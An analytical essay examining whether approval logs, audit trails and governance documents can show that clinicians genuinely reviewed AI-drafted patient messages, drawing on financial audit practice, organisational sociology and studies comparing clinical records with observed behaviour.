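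The three rows about the reply to the dizzy patient give a user number, "Physician 417", but nothing in them identifies that user as the person responsible for checking AI drafts. They also don't contain the physician's permissions at 16:03:31, though the hospital may keep those in another system. The window is easier to establish, because the reply could not go out until the physician sent it. No row records whether the physician could use that window with a full waiting room.

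The gaps matter more when software acts before a person reviews its output. Suppose the portal sent routine replies by itself and gave a nurse ten minutes to recall them. The log entry "Reply sent, supervisor: nurse 12" would be the same whether nurse 12 was on duty or at home. To show that the nurse could have intervened, the hospital would also need records that the nurse was on duty, could recall messages, and received the alert with time to act on it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks separately whether a log has fields for the system, time, input, output and operator, and whether people can disregard, override or reverse an output in time.

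Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, saying it provides "legibility, not truthfulness". Someone may have labelled the events falsely, left some out or selected the convenient ones, and a readable record can still describe an incompetent decision.

The argument for necessity is also limited, because its conclusion is close to true by definition. Janssen assumes a log without typing or relations and then points out that it cannot answer questions that depend on them. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if organisations' existing records already contain both features. A planned experiment would test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records. One panel would see only an action log, another the log with information about where things came from, and the third a record with both typing and relations. If the panel with the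 bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. The July version contains no results because Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a common format for exchanging data between health systems. The current working version of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires a label on every item of health data that AI has influenced, but the label does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the item. An earlier draft that HL7 put to a vote included a code meaning that a clinician had "reviewed and asserted" content from an AI system. HL7 has since removed its experimental provenance codes.

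HL7 also defines a fuller provenance record, which can name the AI system, the prompt, the data the AI received and a human "verifier". This record is optional, and naming a verifier does not establish what authority or time that person had. It could still fill an important gap, because in the dizzy patient's case the list of data would show that the model never received the emergency department's note. The scheme can also be quick to set up. According to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), notes from a meeting hosted by a software company, one developer did so in about a day and runs it in two German practices with about ten doctors.

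Investigators can combine an audit trail with a staff rota and a table of permissions if the hospital has kept all three and can match them by time. Together, these records could establish that the physician had the authority and opportunity to intervene, but not that the physician would have noticed a serious error.

### Tamper-proof records and informative records

Suppliers often advertise logs that nobody can secretly alter. A common method gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that any later change creates a detectable mismatch. Janssen calls this property integrity and distinguishes it from answerability, whether the record can settle the question at hand. Integrity supports the claim that a record is authentic, but an authentic record can still be false or irrelevant.

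Wang and colleagues interviewed nurses who described authentic but false records. One said that she had to mark a blood transfusion as finished at the calculated time even when the blood was still running. A tamper-proof system would preserve that entry. It would also preserve the physician's signature on the dizzy patient's reply, but the signature's likelihood ratio would still be 1.

Integrity matters for records that are already informative. In the invented example, 20 percent of careless reviewers left an entry for opening the chart. If they could insert an entry after a complaint, and 60 percent ended up with one, the ratio would fall from 4.5 to 1.5, and the entry would raise a 50 percent belief only to 60 percent. Tamper protection prevents such insertions. It does not stop careless reviewers who know that auditors count openings from opening the chart for a second, and the ratio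 would fall just as far if that brought the share with an entry to 60 percent.

Confusing the two properties can also affect a patient's later care. An earlier draft of the HL7 guide suggested that later users might be able to rely on an AI's results "with less scrutiny" if a human had verified them. That is reasonable if the verification entry is evidence of a real check. But if it records only a compulsory click, which careless reviewers make as often as careful ones, the next clinician may check less carefully because of it.

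## The argument that these records show intent rather than operation

A committee approves an AI tool in spring and a physician clicks "send" in autumn. Both leave entries that could look the same if nobody had checked anything. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, separates documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like at a specific decision. Critics who draw this distinction rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

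1. Organisations write policies and approve deployments before anyone uses the AI on patients.
2. A sign-off looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about the output.
3. The people who keep the records gain from their looking complete.
4. Practice drifts while the paperwork stays in order.
5. So the records do not show that oversight operated.

The argument concludes only that these records cannot prove oversight worked, not that it failed. A hospital with excellent reviewers could hold the same documents as one with careless reviewers.

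### Policies and approvals come before use

A rule that a hospital wrote in August cannot show what a physician did in November. But some governance documents are written after the launch. Emory's upgrade notes record that its team changed the drafting instructions after a new model arrived, and a committee's later minutes might record that members read the error reports and restricted the tool. Such documents are evidence of oversight, and so are minutes of a thorough discussion before the launch.

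Critics therefore have to narrow the premise to documents that state what people will do, because other documents record what people examined and decided. A hospital that can produce only a policy, a role description and a go-live certificate has shown that it had a plan. Even excellent minutes would not settle the dizzy patient's case, because her physician could send the draft unread while a team monitored the software closely.

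### Sign-offs look alike

The best objection to the second premise is that signing changes behaviour. Physicians may read a draft more carefully if they have to answer for it under their own name. Critics can accept this. If a signing rule made more reviewers careful, an auditor could start with more confidence that a physician had reviewed any given reply carefully, but the signature on that reply would still have a likelihood ratio of 1. The effect would also need evidence, such as a comparison of how well physicians review drafts with and without the rule.

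Financial auditors have dealt with the same problem for years. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of US public companies assess their internal controls every year, and at larger companies an independent auditor attests to that assessment. Many of these controls are reviews in which a manager looks over figures and signs. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010 and found 46 in which the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls. They frequently cited poor testing of management reviews.

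Problems of this kind led PCAOB staff to issue their alert in October 2013. The alert is staff guidance on existing standards and does not create rules. It warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself", but an auditor can still use the signature to identify whom to question and which occasion to examine.

### What auditors examine instead

An auditor judges a review's design effectiveness partly by who does it, how often and with what information. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor selects specific instances of the review and gathers evidence of what the reviewer did to find and investigate discrepancies, what they concluded, and whether anyone corrected the problem.

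PCAOB staff illustrate this with a company that has four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller (its head of accounting) compares expenses with the previous year and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor picks some of these reviews, obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them, and inspects what the controller presented. If the controller relied on a computer-generated report, the auditor needs evidence that the report was complete and accurate.

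An auditor could examine AI-drafted replies in much the same way. They would select some replies, obtain each draft and the patient's chart as it stood when the physician replied, review the draft independently, and compare the result with what the physician sent. In the dizzy patient's case, the auditor would find the emergency department's note, judge whether it was safe to tell her to wait, and ask what the physician had done about the fall. They would also check whether the model had received the note, as a financial auditor checks the controller's report. This is possible only if the hospital kept the draft and enough information to reconstruct the chart from that time.

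### Where the comparison with clinical judgement is weak

The controller's discrepancies are numbers, and the chief financial officer has set the threshold in advance. But two competent physicians may disagree about whether dizziness on a new tablet calls for a phone call the same day, so an auditor's different answer does not prove that the physician reviewed the draft badly. A clinical audit would need several independent reviewers, or cases in which the draft contained a clear error. The reviewers would also need to not know what happened to the patient, because a warning sign looks more obvious after she has fallen again.

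A controller who does one review a month can reasonably write a page of notes about it, but the dizzy patient's physician spent 81 seconds on the entire reply. Financial auditors also look for errors large enough, alone or together, to distort a company's accounts, but a single bad reply can seriously harm a patient even if the department's error rate is low.

Some financial reviews, however, depend heavily on judgement, such as reviews of estimated asset values, and these show what might happen if hospitals copied the paperwork. For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) held 24 interviews about such reviews with accounting staff at eight public companies, and another eight with the companies' external auditors. Company staff said that documenting a judgement in detail raised new questions, which then required more documentation. They thought that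 this kept increasing costs with little or no improvement in the controls, although most interviewees believed that the law had improved financial reporting.

Eight companies are a small sample, and staff who must produce the documentation have an obvious reason to complain about it. Bodies affiliated with the accounting profession and with financial executives also supported the research. But the warning is plausible for hospitals, where a physician who must explain every reply in writing may have less time to check the next one. Hospitals would probably learn more by having someone repeat a sample of reviews than by asking for longer notes on all of them. Janssen similarly predicts that if organisations add more entries to software logs without recording what the events mean legally or how they are related, the extra entries will add less and less to oversight, though nobody has tested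 this yet.

### Who gains from complete records

A hospital's interest in looking good does not make its records false. Complete records help it satisfy an inspector or defend itself in court, but it has a strong interest in keeping them accurate, because a lawyer who exposes one false entry can discredit the rest. Software also creates most of an audit trail automatically.

Critics can make this argument without alleging dishonesty. If hospitals with poor oversight work as hard on their records as hospitals with good oversight, complete records do not help an outsider tell them apart. Financial auditors treat an interest in the result as a reason for independent testing. According to the PCAOB alert, people who test a control are less objective if they report to those who operate it, and the outside auditor should personally do more of the testing when the control is riskier. A hospital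 department that audits its own sign-offs has the same lack of independence.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, a classic sociology article, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained how paperwork and practice can diverge without anyone planning a deception. They argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures that society considers proper, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Since the formal rules often fit the work badly, organisations cope by decoupling the two, keeping the formal structure in good order while staff do the work as circumstances require.

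Meyer and Rowan used hospitals as one example, writing that they "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. In organisations like these, inspection tends to become a ceremony, because a real inspection could expose the gap between rules and work. Outside accreditors and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials and official categories at face value. Meyer and Rowan called this shared assumption that professionals are doing their jobs properly a "logic of confidence".

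Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff often make things work informally, and the article takes no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall. Decoupling can make a hospital's oversight look better than it is, as when a department has a perfect policy but does no real checking. It can also make oversight look worse than it is, as when a department neglects its policy but its physicians phone every patient with a worrying symptom.

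The article proposes a theory for others to test, and it describes organisations from half a century ago. It makes the third premise more believable by showing how honest people could keep a misleading folder for years, but it cannot prove that any particular hospital has one.

### Two deployments at an NHS hospital

If Meyer and Rowan are right, hospitals are likely to complete the formal items that outsiders expect sooner than the arrangements that would reveal how well a tool performs. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence. The team, working at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in Nuneaton, England, drew up a checklist of 46 items that a hospital should have in place before using an AI tool. Staff then applied it retrospectively to two of the trust's projects: a tool that detects fractures on X-rays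 and an AI-supported pathway for prostate MRI scans. An item scored 1 if it had been present at go-live or at the start of the pilot, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent.

| Area | Items | Fracture tool | Prostate MRI pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 6 | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| Procurement, liability and financial risk | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| Use-case definition | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
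| Clinical safety and accountability | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
| Operational and technical integration | 5 | 4 (80%) | 3 (60%) |
| Local validation and performance | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| Workforce readiness and human factors | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |

In both projects, the trust had completed every item on information governance and most on procurement. It had done much less to prepare staff, test the AI on local patients, or decide how to monitor it and when to stop it. Adesuyi and colleagues report that the trust then developed its monitoring reactively, and that staff confidence in the fracture tool varied between shifts. The fracture tool's scores add up to a respectable 35 out of 46, or 76 percent, which would hide its score of 2 out of 5 for monitoring.

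The fracture tool scored 6 out of 7 on clinical safety and accountability, a higher percentage than it scored on procurement, so the figures do not consistently show finished paperwork alongside neglected safety. Each area has only five to seven items, so a single item moves a score by 14 to 20 percentage points.

The more serious limit is that the study is circular, as Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge. They built the checklist from gaps they had noticed in these same projects, so using it on them was bound to reveal those gaps. The raters belonged to the trust's own clinical AI and governance team and did not rate the projects blind, and the study did not measure how far they agreed. Both projects involved medical imaging at one trust, and the prostate pathway was still an early pilot.

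The checklist also measures preparation, so a hospital could write a monitoring plan and stop rules, score 5 out of 5, and never look at the data. The study therefore supports only the claim that a hospital's records on data protection and contracts can be nearly complete when its arrangements for noticing and stopping a failing AI are not.

### Approvals that outlive what was approved

The clearest recent statement of the premise about drift is Erpenbach's July 2026 article on company boards, *Board Oversight of AI*. It argues that a system can keep its approval, documentation and place on the risk register while its role quietly changes. The supplier may update the model, someone may connect it to a new data source, or staff may come to rely on it more. A tool introduced to support a decision can then end up making the decision, with a person signing off "as a formality". Staff may also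 start to use a document-summarising tool to rank or screen documents, which has different legal consequences.

AI-drafted replies could easily spread beyond their approved use. A hospital might approve them for questions about appointments and forms, and a year later physicians might also be using them for questions about side effects. The approval would still be genuine and unexpired, but the committee would never have considered a message from a patient who becomes dizzy on a new medication.

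The obvious objection is that nobody has shown how often this happens. Erpenbach gives no figures, and there is little research on clinical AI in live use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies and reports on how clinical AI performed or was overseen after development. Few monitored a tool directly in live care, and the direct evidence came mostly from high-income countries and disproportionately from radiology. Some hospitals also notice changes, as Emory did with its new model.

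Critics can reply that their premise does not depend on drift being common. An old approval looks the same whether or not practice has changed, so it cannot rule out a change. But the mere possibility of drift is a poor reason to dismiss last month's approval of a tool that nobody has altered.

Financial auditors have a sensible way to decide how much an older test is worth. They give an opinion on a company's controls as of the end of its financial year, but they may test some controls months earlier. They then have to do what they call roll-forward work to bring the results up to date. Under the standards that the PCAOB alert explains, the amount of new evidence they need depends on:

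- the risk and nature of the control, and the results of the earlier test
- how much evidence the auditor obtained at that time
- how much time has passed
- whether the company's controls may have changed significantly since

Asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough for a simple control after a short interval, but probably not for a subjective control or after a significant change. PCAOB inspectors nevertheless found that one audit team had relied on questions alone to cover a six-month gap, even for higher-risk controls. By the same reasoning, Emory's move to a new model in April 2026 would call for new evidence about its reviewers as well as its drafts, because physicians who had learned to spot the old model's typical errors might miss the new one's.

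Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the organisation approved it. Major updates and new connections to other software could reopen the approval. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes something similar for clinical AI, and usefully adds that a named person outside the team that deployed the tool should be able to trigger a review. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it works. Both would also generate more records. Erpenbach calls approval workflows, audit trails and human oversight the "backbone" of responsible AI use, which is compatible with the defenders' view that outsiders cannot check oversight without records.

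### Audit trails record conduct, not intent

The main conceptual objection is that "intent" describes only some of the records. A policy expresses an intention, but the row "Reply sent" at 16:03:31 records something the physician did. Poursoltan and colleagues treat edits, overrides and acceptances as evidence that review itself generates. If an audit trail shows that the physician opened the emergency department's note and then rewrote the advice because of the fall, it would be unreasonable to call this evidence of intent alone. An approval log also records a completed act, the physician's acceptance, rather than an intention.

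This objection defeats the argument as critics usually state it. They can keep much of their case, but only if they make a separate claim about each kind of record.

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Governance document | A plan, or a decision by a committee | That staff followed the plan, and still do |
| Approval log | Someone's acceptance of an output or a system | That they examined it first |
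| Audit trail | Actions in the software | That the actions amounted to a check likely to catch a serious error |

The claim about audit trails is the weakest of these, because it depends on which actions the software recorded.

Critics can find a better argument about audit trails in the work of Michael Power, an accounting scholar who popularised the term "audit society" for the spread of auditing into every kind of organisation. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) argues that an entry in an audit trail describes an action in terms of some institutional purpose, so it is "never simply 'what happened'". In his account, people first reduce what they do to simple, standardised traces, often using software, and the organisation then adds up these traces into an account of its performance.

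In the dizzy patient's case, the software records 81 seconds of a physician's attention as three rows. Suppose the hospital's quality department counts every "Reply sent" row as a review and reports that clinicians reviewed 100 percent of AI drafts. Every row is authentic and nobody has lied, but the department introduced the word "reviewed" when it decided what to count. An outsider who sees only the percentage cannot detect this, but one who obtains the rows and the department's definition of "reviewed" can.

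Power also uses a distinction between two kinds of decoupling. In the kind that Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation has a policy but does not put it into practice. In means-ends decoupling, people do carry out the procedure, but its link to the original purpose is uncertain and data collection becomes an end in itself. An example would be physicians who open every chart for a second because auditors count the openings. The audit trail would prove that they followed the procedure, but not that they exercised oversight. *The contractual vacuum*, which concerns public bodies that buy AI, similarly warns that oversight without information risks becoming "a ritual rather than a safeguard".

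Power's model is a theory, which *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents as an answer to critics of Power's earlier work. Power also argues that recording something can give it visibility and practical force that it would otherwise lack, so the model does not imply that audit trails are always empty. If a hospital starts to log whether physicians open the source chart, checking the chart might become a normal part of answering a message.

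## Recorded checks compared with what clinicians did and caught

Researchers can test whether a record is accurate by watching the work it describes. They have done this for physical examinations, surgical checklists and medication checks, which clinicians record much as they record the review of an AI output, with a completed field, a tick or a signature. Other researchers have given physicians AI outputs with known errors and counted how many of the errors they corrected before signing.

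### Examinations in emergency notes

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine emergency medicine residents (licensed doctors still in training) through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. The observers noted which parts of the body each resident examined, and the researchers used audio recordings to identify the symptoms discussed. The residents did not know that the study was about the accuracy of their notes.

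Physicians documented 1,429 examinations of a body system that an observer could have seen, such as listening to the lungs. Observers confirmed 760 (53.2 percent). Recordings confirmed only 38.5 percent of the body systems that physicians documented asking about. This figure is low partly because physicians often used a stock phrase meaning that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2 percent.

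Each note had two signatures, the resident's and a supervising physician's. An approval log would have listed both names for every visit, whether or not the examinations in the note had taken place.

The notes were fairly reliable for parts of the body that the physician had a medical reason to examine and very unreliable for others. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, physicians documented 55 examinations of those areas, and observers confirmed all but three. They also documented 33 examinations of the same patients' ears, noses or throats, and observers confirmed only six. The pattern was similar for patients with chest pain or breathlessness. US payment rules at the time rewarded long documentation, and record systems could insert standard text automatically, but the study could not measure how much either contributed to the unconfirmed entries.

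The sample was small, with nine physicians from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick examination or one done while they were out of the room, so some of the unconfirmed examinations probably did happen. Observer error is less likely to explain why 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations were unconfirmed, because the same observers missed almost no abdominal ones.

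If the pattern carries over to AI, a record that a physician reviewed a draft will be most believable for the part that answers the patient's question. The dizzy patient's physician had an obvious reason to read the advice about dizziness, but less reason to open an emergency department note not mentioned in the draft.

### Surgical checklists on video

An operating team goes through a surgical safety checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At Copenhagen University Hospital the checklist has 28 items, and a nurse ticks them off in the patient's electronic record. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the ticks with video and audio recordings of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021. On average, the nurses had ticked 89 percent of the items, but the recordings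 showed teams completing only 47 percent.

| Item | Operations with a tick | Operations where researchers saw it done |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before incision | 45 | 45 |
| Site of surgery, before incision | 45 | 34 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 43 | 3 |
| Pulse oximeter check | 36 | 1 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count | 42 | 15 |

Part of this gap arises because the researchers accepted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but without announcing it. They had also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early for the final stage of the checklist, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the table that nobody had counted the sponges.

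Other discrepancies are harder to excuse. People cannot introduce themselves silently, although some may have made their introductions at another point in the day. The nurses also recorded the final stage as completed in 42 operations, but the video showed it in only 36, so for at least six operations they recorded a team discussion that did not take place.

The row for the site of surgery is a real example of a likelihood ratio of 1. Nurses ticked this item in all 34 operations where someone confirmed the site aloud, and in all 11 where nobody did. The ticks for identity checks before the incision matched the video in all 45 operations, but every team did that check, so it is unclear whether a nurse would have left the box empty if a team had skipped it.

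The researchers also found that an average of 76 percent of the people in the room had stopped their other tasks to listen, a measure the electronic record had no field for.

### Two nurses checking one medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medication before a patient receives it. Whether two signatures are stronger evidence of oversight than one depends on how the second nurse checks.

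In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medication. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The two nurses were supposed to work independently, without telling each other the drug or the dose, because a nurse who has already heard the answer tends to confirm it. They did this for 36 doses, or 1 percent. For another 3,296 doses, or 92.5 percent, a second nurse did check, but the first had told them something about what they should find. The observers did not compare these checks with the recorded signatures, but two names in a log would look the same after either kind of check.

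The mandatory checks did not appear to reduce errors. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses had double-checked and 71 per 100 when they had not, and the difference remained insignificant after statistical adjustment. The study defined errors broadly, including departures from the manufacturer's instructions. Because so few checks were independent, it could not establish whether independent checks work.

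Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the policy did not require it. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 when a second check was optional and only one nurse checked. Only seven of the 416 double-checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses may check more carefully when something worries them enough to ask for a second opinion. They may also have had more time, since nurses who double-checked by choice were less likely to be multitasking.

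The evidence on double checks is mixed. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on the US government's patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes a trial in which nurses cared for a simulated patient. Those who double-checked found more errors than those who checked alone.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that studies often count a documented second check as adherence without finding out whether it was independent or careful. A hospital could therefore cite published evidence that nurses nearly always follow the policy, when that evidence consists of the same kind of signatures the hospital wants to validate.

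A physician who reads an AI draft is in much the same position as the second nurse in Sydney, because the software generates a proposed answer before the physician starts to think about the question.

### Records that proved accurate

Records did much better in some older comparisons. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, found four reports that compared medical records item by item with direct observation, audio recordings or the accounts of standardised patients (people trained to present the same complaint to different doctors). One used audio recordings to check three common tasks. The likelihood ratios below were calculated from that report's rounded percentages.

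| Task | Recorded when the clinician did it | Recorded when the clinician did not | Likelihood ratio of an entry | Likelihood ratio of no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to stop smoking | 31% | 1% | About 31 | 0.70 |
| Advice about alcohol | 29% | 0% | Too high to calculate | 0.71 |
| Blood pressure measurement | 83% | 7% | About 12 | 0.18 |

An entry for any of these tasks is strong evidence that the clinician did it. A missing entry for smoking advice is only weak evidence that the clinician gave none, because clinicians didn't record most of the advice they gave. A missing blood pressure reading is stronger evidence that the clinician didn't take one.

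These results are far better than those for the surgical ticks, probably because of how the entries were made. A physician who has not discussed smoking has little reason to write that they did, and a blood pressure entry needs a number, whereas a checklist item needs only a tick. The comparisons also date from 2009 or earlier, when automatically inserted text was probably less common. One report in the review, which used standardised patients, had a weaker result, with a likelihood ratio of only about 2 for an entry for a necessary action.

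This gives some support to using a reviewer's voluntary, specific notes as evidence of AI oversight. A note by the dizzy patient's physician saying "draft ignores last week's fall, phoned her" would have resembled the smoking advice, whereas a compulsory field marked "AI output reviewed" would resemble the tick for the site of surgery.

Critics of process records also have to be careful not to treat a gap in the record as proof that nothing was done, because clinicians do a good deal that they never write down. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared what the team said with the notes. They found 1,230 major points, defined as those likely to affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if undocumented. The notes recorded 67.6 percent of these correctly and 4.1 percent incorrectly, and omitted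 28.3 percent. In one case, a doctor said that the urinary drain should come out, but the note recorded that it should stay in. Accuracy ranged from 35.5 to 88.9 percent depending on which junior doctor wrote the notes.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a 2024 study of US veterans' care, found similar weaknesses in primary care notes. Researchers compared 49 notes with recordings of the visits, and 31 accurately reflected the issues that patients had raised. If a chart doesn't record a physician's thoughts about an AI draft, that alone is poor evidence that the physician had none.

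### Faulty drafts that physicians sent

Even when a signature is accurate, the signer may have missed a dangerous error. Many physicians did so in Biro and colleagues' April 2025 simulation, in which 20 participants from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts were faulty.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four faulty drafts. One had a typing error in a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

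According to PCMed Project, each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft exactly as the AI had written it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. The child's case was worse, as six to eight physicians changed the wording but left the reply dangerously wrong (11 to 13 edited the draft, and five flagged the problem).

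An approval log of this exercise would have contained 360 entries, 18 for each physician. Eighty would have been for replies that began as faulty drafts, and at least 52 of those replies still contained the error. The entries for the physician who caught every error would look the same as those for the other 19. A log of edits would help an auditor slightly more, because an unedited faulty draft still contains its error. But the auditor would still need to know which drafts were faulty, and could not assume that an edited draft was safe.

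Asking the reviewers would not have revealed the problem either. After the exercise, 75 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90 percent that they were trustworthy, though all but one had sent at least one reply containing an error. A hospital that includes a staff survey in its governance documents could report similar figures.

The experiment was small, and physicians may have taken less care than usual because no real patients were involved. It also had no group that answered the messages without AI, so we can't tell how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. But 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is a high proportion. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might be even less vigilant where errors are rarer.

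Physicians in real clinics can also ignore the AI's draft, and often do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. That must keep some bad drafts from reaching patients, but we can't tell how many from these findings, since a clinician may discard one draft for being too long and send another that is concise but wrong.

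### An AI system that gradually failed

Noticing that a whole system has begun to fail is a different task from catching one bad draft. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed an image from a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong.

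The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, where the AI was wrong every time. Since a heart sound could only be normal or abnormal, every correct answer in that block meant a participant had overridden the AI. Of the 480 classifications participants made in the block, they overrode the AI in 280 and accepted its wrong answer in 200.

Only six participants (12.5 percent) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The share rose to 37.5 percent when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

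Half of the participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. This should have protected them from automation bias, much as the Sydney hospital's policy was supposed to keep the second nurse independent. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group got 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for the others. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated. On balance, they were replacing correct answers with the AI's incorrect ones.

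Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest a reason. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had heard that the system was 96 percent accurate, so when it disagreed with them, they may have concluded that they were wrong.

In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the participants made its results worse. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI would have done alone, so they were catching some of its errors, but they did worse than people working without the AI.

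An approval log would have contained 1,920 completed classifications, each with a name and a time, but would not have distinguished the last ten recordings from the first ten. A more detailed log could also have shown that half of the participants made an independent judgement first. Those participants did no better in this experiment, even though their log would look like much better evidence of oversight. The more detailed log would have one advantage, which is that an auditor who knew the correct diagnoses could compare first and final answers to see where participants had abandoned a correct one.

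A log that stored the AI's recommendation next to the final answer would have been even more useful. It would have shown that participants disagreed with the AI in 58 percent of the last block, so someone monitoring all 48 people could have noticed a failure that most of them missed.

Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians, though experience made no difference to the results. The task was also artificial. Participants could not examine a patient or look at other findings, and few real systems go from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, and the mismatched images in the last block make it difficult to say what caused the results there. The 58 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how physicians perform in a clinic. The experiment does show that people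 can complete every step of a review, including an independent first judgement, while the system they are reviewing fails.

### Dictated notes and the people who corrected them

The best evidence that human review removes errors comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two US health organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

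| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

This is a large improvement, and people now cite it in favour of reviewing AI drafts. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These figures match those in the last column, which are percentages of notes, not of errors. More importantly, they combine the work of two groups of reviewers. Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors from 468 to 41, and the physicians who signed the notes then reduced it to 21.

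Physicians still roughly halved the significant errors that reached them and added information to 59 of the notes, which suggests that sign-off is more than a formality. But a hospital that gives its physicians a scribe's raw draft has removed the transcriptionists, who did most of the correcting. Their job was to correct the text, and they could check it against the recording. A physician usually has to rely on memory and fit the review in between patients.

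Some physicians clearly had not read their notes closely, if at all, before signing them. When transcriptionists cannot make out a passage, they leave question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Other errors were much harder to see. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

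An approval log would have contained a signature for each of the 217 notes, including the 17 with significant errors and the 16 with visible blanks. Its time stamps would not have helped much, because they would have shown that half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after the transcriptionist returned them, but not how long anyone spent reading them.

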